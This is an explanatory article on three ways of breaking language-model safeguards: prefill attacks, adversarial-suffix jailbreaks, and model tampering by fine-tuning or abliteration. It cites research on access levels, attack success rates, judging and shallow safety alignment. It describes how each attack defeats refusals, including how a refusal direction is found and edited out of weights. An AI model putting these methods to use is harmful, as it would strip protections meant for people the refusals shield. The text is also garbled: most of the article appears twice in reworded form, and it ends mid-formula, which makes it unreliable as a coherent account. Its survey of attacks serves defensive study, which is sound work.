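# Prefill attacks, input-based jailbreaks and weight tampering: how three ways of breaking a language model's safeguards compare

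## Three kinds of attack and the access each one needs

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, malicious software or fraud. People have found several ways around these refusals. An *input-based jailbreak* changes only the text that a user sends to the model. *Prefilling*, or a prefill attack, fixes the first words of the model's answer, so that the model continues from them. *Model tampering* changes the model itself, either its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or the internal values it computes while it runs.

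Research papers on all three attacks, aimed at chat models with safety training, appeared within about half a year in 2023. People were already writing jailbreak prompts by hand when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work. Their method searches for an *adversarial suffix*, a string of tokens that goes after a harmful question and makes the model more likely to answer it. In October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that a little fine-tuning (further training) on a small dataset weakens a model's refusals, and that ordinary harmless data also weakens them, but less. In December, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tested what they called priming and most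 later papers call prefilling. They tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and run.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. A visitor to a chat website can change only the question, while someone with the weights on their own machine can do anything described above. An application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers, gives a level of access between these two. Some APIs let the customer write the start of the model's answer, and a few let the customer train the model.

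### How a chat model answers, and how it refuses

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks that are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", for example, most of the probability should fall on "Paris". The software that runs the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If x stands for the user's request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the token at position t comes from

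yₜ ~ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where "~" stands for a random draw and the vertical bar for "given". The probability of a whole answer is the product of these one-token probabilities. The earlier tokens of the answer enter the formula just as the request does, as text to continue, and the calculation is the same whoever put them there.

A model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with markers that divide it into turns. In the typical layout that Zou and colleagues describe, a *system prompt* with the developer's standing instructions comes first, then the user's turn, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model starts writing after that marker. In this layout, the user controls only the words inside the user's turn. The model learns this pattern in training. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on alternating user and assistant turns, according to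 its API reference page, *Create a Message*.

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, which contains a good deal of objectionable material. They later teach it to behave like an assistant, which includes refusing harmful requests. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) lists the usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), train it on comparisons between answers. In a DPO example for safety, a harmful request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, and training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer.

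Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) write in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that safety training often makes a model put high probability on words of refusal right after a harmful request. The training leaves most of what the model knows in place. Kuo and colleagues argue that models carry substantial harmful knowledge from their initial training, so an attacker who fine-tunes one is often just removing the refusal rather than teaching it anything new. If that is right, an attack can be quite easy, because the attacker only has to get past the refusal.

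### What each attack changes

Input-based jailbreaks range from role-play scenarios that someone typed by hand to strings that no person would write. Adversarial suffixes belong to the latter sort, and the way they work explains a lot about the other attacks. The user's question, x, stays as it is. The attacker picks a short opening that an obliging answer would have, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and searches for a suffix s that makes this opening as likely as possible. In symbols, the search minimises

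L = −log P(ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ | x, s)

It does so with *gradients*, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower L. The program uses the gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Zou and colleagues expected that a model which had begun to agree would usually carry on, and they were mostly right. On Vicuna, their method obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours.

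An attacker needs a model's weights to compute the gradients used to build a suffix, but anyone with chat access can use the finished suffix, since it is only text. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on small open models and pasted them into commercial chatbots. The attacks transferred very unevenly, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The researchers suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Providers have since retired or replaced those models, so the figures are no guide to current ones, but a person with only a chat window may still benefit from somebody else's access to weights.

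Prefilling skips the search. The attacker writes the opening tokens ŷ₁ to ŷₖ straight into the assistant's turn, and the model draws its first token of its own at position k+1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

Prefilling leaves the request x unchanged but adds the start of a compliant answer to the context in which the model chooses its next word, making a refusal an unlikely continuation. Struppek and colleagues give this as the reason the attack works, and it fits with the idea of *shallow safety alignment*, safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Prefilling inserts the tokens ŷ₁ to ŷₖ directly, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a suffix that makes them probable. Vega and colleagues made much the same observation about the work of Zou and colleagues, who had assumed that an attacker can add nothing after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That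 assumption is fair for a closed commercial model but unnecessary for a model on the attacker's own computer.

Developers routinely prefill for ordinary reasons. For example, a travel site's program might ask for the population of Lisbon in JSON, a common format for structured data, and supply the first character of the answer, an opening curly brace. In the formula, k is 1 and ŷ₁ is the brace. The model can no longer begin with a pleasantry, and the most likely continuation is a field name, a number and a closing brace. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers, recommended prefilling to get JSON, skip preambles and keep a character consistent in role play. Anthropic's current reference page gives a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the answer written up to an open bracket, so that the model only has to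 supply the letter. In the example in DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the caller opens a Python code block and the model fills it in. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* lists protection against jailbreaks among the uses, since a business that runs a chatbot can also write the start of an answer. All of these uses work the same way as the attack and differ from it only in the request and the words of the prefix.

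Model tampering is the broadest of the three kinds of attack. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any modification of a model's weights or of its latent activations, the values that pass between its layers as it processes text. Changing the weights is called parameter-level manipulation, and its best-known form is the *fine-tuning attack*, which trains the model further on a small dataset so that it stops refusing. Another attack uses a finding by Arditi and others, cited by Kuo and colleagues, that a single direction in the activations largely governs refusal. The attacker computes this *refusal direction* as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Subtracting it while the model runs suppresses refusals, and *abliteration* makes the change permanent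 by editing the direction out of the weights.

Kuo and colleagues discuss abliteration together with prefilling as attacks that take little compute, because abliteration, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't need gradients. But the two attacks need very different access, since abliteration changes the model's weights and prefilling leaves them as the developer released them.

### Four levels of access

| Who the attacker is | Attacks within reach | Skill and computing | Protections the attacker can switch off |
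|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Input-based jailbreaks, including suffixes that someone else built on an open model | Skill with words, or a prompt to copy; for an optimised suffix, one to two hours of computing per prompt and an open model to search on | None |
| API user who may prefill | Input-based jailbreaks and prefilling | A few lines of code; under a minute to write a prefill by hand | The system prompt, which the caller writes, and the model's control over its opening words; the provider's filters stay on |
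| API user who may fine-tune | Input-based jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks; prefilling too if the API allows it | A file of ten or more examples; the provider's computers do the training, in minutes or hours | Part or all of the refusal training; the provider's filters and its checks on training data stay on |
| Holder of the weights | All three, alone or in combination | Hardware that can run the model, and anything from a one-line prefill to a full training run | Everything, including filters, system prompt and refusal training |

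Chat users control only the text of their own turn, because the provider's server places what they type inside that turn and adds the markers itself. Vega and colleagues point out that any application built this way is safe from priming, whether the model is open or closed. A chat user who asks the model to begin its reply with particular words is making a request that the model can refuse, so this counts as an input-based jailbreak.

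A program that calls an API usually sends the whole conversation with every request. On Anthropic's API, this includes the system prompt and the earlier assistant turns, and the caller can put any text in them. If the last message belongs to the assistant, the model continues from where that message stops, which is called prefilling. The API returns an error for models that don't support this, so access to prefilling can vary between models from the same company. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a replacement for the legitimate uses of prefilling, a setting that restricts the answer to a JSON layout the developer specifies.

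Prefilling therefore needs no access to weights wherever an API permits it, and several do. DeepSeek offers it as a beta feature, and Groq's *Assistant Message Prefilling* supports it for any text model the company hosts. The levels in the table describe routes to a model, and the same model can have several. Even people without suitable hardware can use an open-weight model through a hosting company's API, but they are then subject to that company's rules and filters, which downloading the model avoids. For a *hosted model*, one that people can reach only through its provider's website or API, the attack is possible only if the provider allows prefilling.

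Fine-tuning through an API lets a customer change a model's weights without having a copy of them. The customer uploads a file of examples, waits minutes or hours, and then calls the new model by its own name. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. Che and colleagues report that Qi's team found as few as 10 examples, OpenAI's minimum, could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5. On Microsoft's Azure platform, software screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. Screening the data can't be enough by itself if Qi and colleagues are right that harmless data also weakens refusals. Testing the finished model is more likely to catch that.

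This level of access is also shrinking, at least at OpenAI. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Tessl, a software company, wrote on its blog after the announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This is a secondhand account, and the terms may have changed since.

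Anyone who holds the weights can use all the methods above and others besides. They write the whole input, including the markers, so they can prefill whatever they like. They can also compute gradients, which makes suffix searches possible, and fine-tune or abliterate the model. A provider can protect a hosted model with an *external filter*, a separate system that screens requests or answers. As Struppek and colleagues note, someone running a model locally can leave the filter out, so the developer must rely on the safeguards trained into the weights. The same is true of leaked weights. A provider can withdraw a prefill or fine-tuning feature, as OpenAI is doing, but it can't take back weights that people have already copied.

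Someone who holds the weights can also combine the attacks, as Kuo and colleagues did on Llama models of different sizes, using a set of harmful requests called BeaverTails. On the model with three billion weights, a fixed generic prefill got harmful answers to 37% of requests, abliteration to 59%, and abliteration followed by the prefill to 89%. On the model with eight billion weights, adding the prefill to abliteration raised the rate only from 85% to 86%. The abliteration figures are generous because they count an attack as successful if any one of dozens of settings produced a harmful answer. Still, combining the attacks helped a lot on the smaller model, and a customer whose API offers only prefilling couldn't have done it.

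The table's comparison of attack times is fair for a suffix built afresh for each request, but less so for one that is reused. Vega and colleagues measured about one second per prompt for a helper model to write a prefill, on one data-centre graphics processor handling 20 prompts at a time. They estimated one to two hours per prompt for optimisation methods like the suffix search. A universal suffix works across many requests, so the search time is spread over all of them, and an attacker who copies one from the internet can skip the search until the developer trains the model to resist that suffix. Struppek and colleagues note that input-based jailbreaks are often easier to carry out once somebody has found them, but tend to stop working when a new model version arrives. Tampered models can also be reused. For their own experiments, Struppek and colleagues used an abliterated version of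 Google's Gemma 3 that someone had already published, so they didn't have to edit the model themselves.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. Small models run on modest machines, but the largest open models need much more powerful ones. Struppek and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits.

### Measuring whether an attack worked

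Researchers report results as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. With R for the set of test requests and J for the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for not,

ASR = (1 / |R|) × Σ J(r, answer to r), summed over every request r in R

The test sets contain hundreds of requests. For instance, Struppek and colleagues mainly use ClearHarm, a list of 179 requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Vega and colleagues use 485 requests from the Harmful Behaviors list published by Zou's team.

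The judge is nearly always another language model, since a study can produce far more answers than people could read. Kuo and colleagues use a judge that reads a request with its answer and returns "Yes" or "No". Struppek and colleagues use two judges. One returns a yes or no, and the other rates how much the answer would help with the harmful aim. Their main results count an attack as successful only if the first returns yes and the second gives a high enough rating. Neither judge receives the prefill, so the attacker's words can't count as the model's misbehaviour.

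Vega and colleagues used a model called Llama Guard to judge whether answers were harmful, and checked it against human reading of the same answers. For priming attacks on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, Llama Guard put the success rate at 66% and the human reader put it at 91%. The team thought Llama Guard gave too much weight to apologetic phrases, since a model may say sorry and then give a long harmful answer anyway. The human figure is imperfect too, because a single author did all the reading. But a 25-point error is larger than many of the differences between attacks that papers in this field report, so I would not read much into a gap of five or ten points between two studies with different judges.

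## Three kinds of attack and the access each one needs

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have further trained to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, malicious software or fraud. People have found several ways around these refusals. An *input-based jailbreak* changes only the text the user sends. *Prefilling*, or a prefill attack, fixes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from them. *Model tampering* changes the model itself, either its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or the internal values it computes while it runs.

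Papers on all three attacks against chat models with safety training appeared within about half a year in 2023. People were already writing jailbreak prompts by hand when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for an *adversarial suffix*, a string of text added after a harmful question to make the model more likely to answer it. In October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that further training on a small dataset, called fine-tuning, weakens a model's refusals, and that even harmless data does so to a lesser extent. In December, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tested priming, which most later papers call prefilling, on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families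 of *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and run.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. A visitor to a chat website can change only the question, while someone with the weights on their own machine can do anything described above. Customers of an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's computers, fall between the two. Some APIs let the caller write the beginning of the model's answer, and a few let the caller train the model.

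### How a chat model answers, and how it refuses

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks that are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", for example, most of the probability should fall on "Paris". The software that runs the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If x stands for the user's request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the token at position t comes from

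yₜ ~ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where "~" stands for a random draw and the vertical bar for "given". The probability of a whole answer is the product of these one-token probabilities. The earlier tokens of the answer enter the formula just as the request does, as text to continue, and the calculation is the same whoever put them there.

A conversation reaches the model as a single run of tokens, with markers that divide it into turns. In the typical layout that Zou and colleagues describe, a *system prompt* with the developer's standing instructions comes first, then the user's turn, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model begins to write. In this layout the user controls only the words inside the user's turn. The model learns this pattern in training. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on alternating user and assistant turns, according to its API reference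 page, *Create a Message*.

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which contains a good deal of objectionable material, and then teach it to behave like an assistant. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) lists the usual methods for this second stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), use comparisons between answers. A DPO example for safety contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, and training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer.

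*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) describes how safety training often leads a model to put high probability on words of refusal right after a harmful request. The training leaves most of what the model knows in place. Kuo and colleagues argue that models carry substantial harmful knowledge from their first training, so an attacker who fine-tunes one is often just removing the refusal and teaching it nothing new. If that is right, an attack can take little effort, because the attacker only has to overcome the model's tendency to refuse.

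### What each attack changes

Input-based jailbreaks range from role-play scenarios that someone typed by hand to strings that no person would write. Adversarial suffixes are of the latter sort, and the way they work explains a lot about prefilling too. The user's question, x, stays as it is. The attacker picks a short opening that an obliging answer would have, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and searches for a suffix s that makes this opening as likely as possible. In symbols, the search minimises

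L = −log P(ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ | x, s)

It does so with *gradients*, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower L. The program uses them to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries a batch, keeps the best and repeats. Zou and colleagues expected that a model which has begun to agree will usually carry on, and their results mostly supported this. On Vicuna, their method obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviours.

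Computing the gradients requires access to the weights, but using the finished suffix doesn't, because it is only text. The team built suffixes on small open models, including Vicuna, and then tried them on commercial chatbots. Success rates were up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The team suspected that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Those chatbots are several generations old, and the figures are no guide to current models. But because suffixes can transfer between models, someone with only chat access may still benefit from another person's access to weights.

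Prefilling skips the search. The attacker writes the opening tokens ŷ₁ to ŷₖ straight into the assistant's turn, and the model draws its first token of its own at position k+1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

Prefilling leaves the request x unchanged but adds the start of a compliant answer to the context in which the model chooses its next word, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. Struppek and colleagues give this as the reason the attack works, and it fits with the idea of *shallow safety alignment*, safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. The suffix search looks for an input that makes ŷ₁ to ŷₖ probable, while prefilling inserts those tokens directly. Vega and colleagues started from much the same observation. The suffix work had assumed that an attacker can add nothing after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is reasonable for a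 closed commercial model but unnecessary for a model on the attacker's own computer.

Developers prefill for ordinary reasons. A travel site that wants the population of Lisbon in JSON, a common format for structured data, can send the question, ask for JSON, and supply the first character of the answer, an opening curly brace. In the formula, k is 1 and ŷ₁ is the brace. The model can no longer begin with a pleasantry, and the most likely continuation is a field name, a number and a closing brace. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers, recommended the technique for this purpose and for skipping preambles or keeping a character consistent in role play. Anthropic's current reference page gives a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, with the answer already written up to an open bracket, so that the model has only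 to supply the letter. In DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the caller opens a Python code block and the model fills it in. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* lists protection against jailbreaks among the uses, since a business that runs a chatbot can also write the start of an answer. All of these work by the same mechanism as the attack and differ from it only in the request and the words of the prefix.

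Model tampering is the broadest of the three kinds of attack. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) use the term for modifications to a model's weights or to its latent activations, the values that pass between its layers as it processes text. Changing the weights is called parameter-level manipulation. Its best-known form is the *fine-tuning attack*, which trains the model further on a small dataset so that it stops refusing. Another form, *abliteration*, relies on a finding by Arditi and others, which Kuo and colleagues build on, that a single direction in the activations largely governs refusal. The attacker finds this *refusal direction* by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Subtracting it while the model runs suppresses refusals, and abliteration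 makes the change permanent by editing the direction out of the weights.

Kuo and colleagues group abliteration with prefilling as attacks that need little compute, because abliteration, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't require gradients. But the two need very different access, since abliteration changes the model's weights and prefilling leaves them as the developer released them.

### Four levels of access

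| Who the attacker is | Attacks within reach | Skill and computing | Protections the attacker can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Input-based jailbreaks, including suffixes that someone else built on an open model | Skill with words, or a prompt to copy; for an optimised suffix, one to two hours of computing per prompt and an open model to search on | None |
| API user who may prefill | Input-based jailbreaks and prefilling | A few lines of code; under a minute to write a prefill by hand | The system prompt, where the caller writes it, and the model's control over its opening words; the provider's filters stay on |
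| API user who may fine-tune | Input-based jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks; prefilling too if the API allows it | A file of ten or more examples; the provider's computers do the training, in minutes or hours | Part or all of the refusal training; the provider's filters and its checks on training data stay on |
| Holder of the weights | All three, alone or in combination | Hardware that can run the model, and anything from a one-line prefill to a full training run | Everything, including filters, system prompt and refusal training |

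Chat users have little access because the provider's server puts their text inside the user's turn and adds the turn markers itself. Vega and colleagues point out that any application that works this way is safe from priming, whether the model is open or closed. A chat user can still ask the model to begin its reply with particular words, but the model can refuse, and Zou and colleagues describe the trick as only marginally successful when people try it by hand.

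A program that calls an API usually sends the whole conversation with every request. On Anthropic's API, that includes the system prompt and the earlier assistant turns, which the caller can write freely. If the last message is an assistant message, the model continues from where that message ends. Only some models support this prefilling, and the API returns an error for the rest, so access can vary between models from the same company. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a replacement for some innocent uses of prefilling, a setting that makes the answer follow a JSON layout the developer specifies, without a prefix.

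Prefilling therefore doesn't require access to the weights if an API permits it, and Struppek and colleagues note that several do. DeepSeek offers it as a beta feature, and Groq's *Assistant Message Prefilling* supports any text model that the company hosts. The levels in the table describe routes to a model, and the same model can have several. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company's API is an API user, subject to that company's rules and filters, which don't apply to someone who downloads the same model. A *hosted model* is one that people can reach only through its provider's website or API, so the provider's rules on prefilling determine whether the attack is possible.

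Fine-tuning through an API is an odd case, because the customer changes the weights without holding them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. The customer uploads a file, waits minutes or hours, and then calls the new model under its own name. Che and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues' finding that as few as 10 examples could undo GPT-3.5's safeguards, so the smallest file OpenAI accepts may be enough. Providers can check both the training data and the finished model. Microsoft's Azure platform stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity in the data, then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. If harmless data also weakens refusals, screening the data isn't enough, and testing the finished model is more likely to catch the problem.

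This level of access is also shrinking, at least at OpenAI. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Tessl, a software company, wrote after the announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but this is a vendor's summary and the terms may have changed since.

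Someone who holds the weights can use every option above and others. They write the whole input, including the markers, so they can prefill whatever they like. They can compute gradients, which makes suffix searches possible, and they can fine-tune or abliterate the model. An *external filter*, a separate system that screens requests or answers, protects a hosted model because it runs on the provider's side. Someone running a model locally can leave the filter out, as Struppek and colleagues note, so the developer must rely on the safeguards trained into the weights. The same is true when weights leak from a company that never meant to release them. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already copied, whereas a provider can withdraw a prefill or fine-tuning feature, as OpenAI is doing.

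People who hold a model's weights can also combine the attacks. Kuo and colleagues tried this on Llama models of different sizes, using a set of harmful requests called BeaverTails. On the model with three billion weights, a fixed generic prefill obtained harmful answers to 37% of requests, abliteration to 59%, and abliteration followed by the prefill to 89%. On the eight-billion model, adding the prefill to abliteration raised the rate only from 85% to 86%. The abliteration figures are lenient, because they count a request as broken if any one of dozens of settings succeeded. Still, the gain on the smaller model is large, and a customer of an API that offers only prefilling couldn't have achieved it.

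The work each attack takes, shown in the table, depends partly on whether the attacker can reuse something already made. Vega and colleagues measured about one second per prompt for a helper model to write a prefill, on one data-centre graphics processor handling 20 prompts at a time, and put optimisation methods like the suffix search at one to two hours per prompt. That comparison is fair for a suffix built afresh for each request. A universal suffix works across many requests, so the time spent building it is shared among them, and copying a published one requires no optimisation. Struppek and colleagues observe that input-based jailbreaks are often easier to carry out once found, but can be brittle and need adapting for new model versions. Tampered models can be reused too. For their own experiments, the same team used an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 that someone had already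 published, so they did not need to edit the model themselves.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. Small models run on modest machines, but the largest open models need much more powerful ones. Even Struppek and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits.

### Measuring whether an attack worked

Researchers report results as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. With R for the set of test requests and J for the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for not,

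ASR = (1 / |R|) × Σ J(r, answer to r)

where the sum runs over every request r in R. The test sets hold some hundreds of requests. Struppek and colleagues, for instance, mainly use ClearHarm, a list of 179 requests that concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The judge is usually another language model, since a study can produce far more answers than people could read. Kuo and colleagues' judge reads a request and its answer, then returns "Yes" or "No". Struppek and colleagues use two judges. One returns a yes or no, and the other rates how much the answer would help with the harmful aim. In the main results, an attack succeeds only if both verdicts meet the required threshold. Neither judge receives the prefill, so the attacker's words can't count as the model's misbehaviour.

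Judges sometimes make big mistakes. Vega and colleagues checked their judge, a model called Llama Guard, against a human reading of the same answers. For priming attacks on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, Llama Guard put the success rate at 66% and the human reader put it at 91%. Llama Guard missed roughly a third of the answers that the reader considered harmful. The team thought it relied too heavily on apologetic phrases, because a model may apologize and still give a long harmful answer. The human reading isn't perfect either, since a single author did all of it. But with a difference of 25 points between judges, a gap of five or ten points between two studies that used different judges means very little.

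Researchers also have to decide how to classify an answer that is harmful in one part and a refusal in another. Vega and colleagues count it as harmful if the model gave substantial harmful content before refusing, because that would satisfy a real attacker. Struppek and colleagues face a newer version of the problem in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before the final answer. A prefill at the start of the reasoning often draws out harmful content there, but the model then refuses in its final answer. They count this as a successful attack, although anyone who looked only at the final answer would record a refusal.

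An attack's success rate means little without a *no-attack baseline*, the rate at which the same model gives harmful answers when someone simply asks. The baseline is often well above zero, and it depends on the requests. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, the ordinary eight-billion-parameter Llama complied with 13% of BeaverTails requests without any attack, and with 5% and 7% of the requests in two other sets. They also tested a version that had gone through Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a kind of training meant to keep a model safe after someone has changed its weights. On HarmBench, one of the sets, a prefill obtained harmful answers from this version 27% of the time, but its baseline was 29%, so the prefill was no more effective than simply asking.

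The baseline also has to allow the same number of tries as the attack. Struppek and colleagues test 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each, so they also put every request to the model 115 times with no prefill. Over those 115 tries, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests. Repeating the request was therefore enough to get most of what a prefill attack would have achieved on that model.

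None of these rates measures the quality of the harmful answers. Vega and colleagues found that successful attacks sometimes gave only very general or possibly wrong information, and that high-quality harmful answers seemed much harder to get than harmful answers in general. Struppek and colleagues didn't check the facts either, but they expect most answers to be largely correct because the same models are accurate on harmless questions. Their own tests cast some doubt on this. When they made OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B skip its reasoning stage, which was the most reliable way to prefill it, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10 to 54 points for almost every kind of prefill. Accuracy may fall less on factual questions than on mathematics, and the average drop on a set of graduate-level science questions was about 15 points.

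## The view that all three exploit refusals that depend on the first few words

Prefills, optimised suffixes and fine-tuning may all exploit one weakness, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that once an attacker gets past the first few tokens of an answer, the model behaves much as it did before its safety training. A model with deep safety alignment could return to a refusal after a bad start.

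The lead author, Xiangyu Qi, also led the 2023 study of fine-tuning attacks. The new paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Its experiments use seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, so the figures describe safety training as it was in 2023 and early 2024. Later work on newer models still accepts the diagnosis. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, starts from the premise that safety training in current language models is shallow.

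### What safety training changes, token by token

These models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. Qi and colleagues tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". To see how much else safety training had changed, the team compared each chat model with its *base model*, the version before safety training, which has only learned to continue text.

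Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the distance between two sets of probabilities. Take a harmful request x and a harmful answer h with tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. At position t, the divergence between the safety-trained ("aligned") model and the base model is

Dₜ = Σ P_aligned(v | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁) × log [ P_aligned(v | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁) ]

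where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. If the two models give the same probabilities, Dₜ is zero. For a simplified example with made-up numbers, imagine that only two tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. At the first position the aligned model gives the refusal 99% and the base model gives it 20%, so D₁ is about 1.5. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer the aligned model gives the refusal 12% and the base model 10%, and the divergence is about 0.002. At that depth the two models are nearly the same.

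Qi and colleagues took the harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5, so the calculation shows what the aligned model would do once a harmful answer was under way. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, where safety training had left the models' predictions largely unchanged.

The team then reversed the prefill attack by forcing base models to begin their answers with a refusal. Without a forced opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. With one of five short refusal openings, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. "I apologize" alone left about 14% of answers harmful in both models, while "I apologize, but I cannot" left 2.1% for Llama-2 and 1.0% for Gemma. A text that begins by refusing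 seldom goes on to comply, and a base model has already learned that pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making refusal openings likely without changing anything else. The aligned Llama-2 model gave no harmful answers with any of these openings, so its training had added a little more than the opening.

The usual training methods also do little to teach a model refusals that extend past the first few words. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and they don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score for its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written next. Later papers give mathematical reasons. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens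 Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get stronger training signals because every later prediction depends on them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theorem that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, keeps the changes near the start of the answer and leaves late positions close to the base model.

### One factorisation, several attacks

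The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. For an opening of k tokens,

P(h | x) = P(h₁, …, hₖ | x) × P(hₖ₊₁, hₖ₊₂, … | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

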